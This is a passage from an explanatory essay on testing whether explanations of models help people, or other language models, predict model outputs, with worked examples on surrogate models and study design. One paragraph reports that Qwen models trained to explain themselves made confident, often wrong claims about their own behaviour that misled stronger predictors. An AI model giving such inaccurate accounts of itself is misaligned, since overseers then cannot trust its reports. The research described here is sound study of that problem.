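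The claim in the paper's abstract that explanations consistently improved people's predictions is too generous. The gain was two more correct answers in every hundred, in a small study, and there was no average gain on the related questions that language models had written freely. People did best when an explanation stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the second question. But an explanation could distract them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous, although the comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer.

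A feeling of understanding is sometimes reliable. In the experiment with graphs, people's ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy when the highlighting was fully correct, but not at any lower level of correctness. But people who use a real model seldom know how accurate an explanation of it is, so they usually can't tell whether to trust the feeling.

### Language models in place of people

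Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have language models make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth tested both people and models. Explanations improved people's accuracy by 2 percentage points, a stronger model's by about 15 and a weaker model's by about 30. These gains are not strictly comparable, since the models could decline to guess. But a model's yes-or-no predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, so the model was a poor substitute for a person.

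Tests with language models can still show whether an explanation contains anything useful for prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines explanations that two Qwen models gave of their own mistakes and unusual behaviour. Five other language models, the strongest of which was Anthropic's Opus 4.8, tried to predict how changes to the prompt would affect that behaviour. The explanations did not help them. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models made specific, confident what-if claims that were often wrong, and these misled predictors that could have done well from the transcript alone.

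### Testing people where the surrogate is wrong

A person who has learned a surrogate can predict the original model only where the two agree. Suppose the first town has the higher air pressure on 95% of days, and we teach people that the wind network subtracts the second reading from the first. If we test them on 20 randomly chosen days, there is a 36% chance that the first town has the higher pressure on all 20, in which case everyone would get a perfect score. But for readings of 1 and 4, they would predict −3 when the network forecasts 3.

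Lower scores are hard to interpret too. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a yes-or-no model in 85% of cases, and people apply the surrogate correctly 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, people will predict the model correctly in

0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78

or 78% of cases. (The second term covers cases where the surrogate is wrong and a person who misapplies it happens to be right.) From this score alone, we cannot tell whether to improve the surrogate or the way we teach it. We could find out by also asking people to predict the surrogate.

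Researchers can also run the surrogate and the model on many inputs, find cases where their outputs differ, and test people on those. People who understand only the surrogate will fail, but those who have also learned its limits may succeed. This may still miss differences on kinds of input that nobody thought to try, like the deeply nested brackets that simplified models got wrong.

### When people fail the test

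If people cannot predict a model's output after seeing an explanation, that counts against the explanation or the way researchers presented it, but it doesn't show that the model cannot be explained. The insulin system and the graph classifier both had short, true explanations. The insulin system followed six simple rules, and the researchers who simulated the classifier knew exactly what decided its output. Yet giving people the insulin rules did not significantly improve their predictions, and many people could not predict the classifier's output even with perfect highlighting.

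Presentation made a large difference in the apartment experiments. People found it much easier to predict the same prices from two visible weights than from eight, and a short note about an unusual apartment removed the harm the visible weights had done. Practice may also matter. Alqaraawi and colleagues limited their study to about 40 minutes per person to avoid tiring participants, and recommend studies that give people days or weeks to get to know a model.
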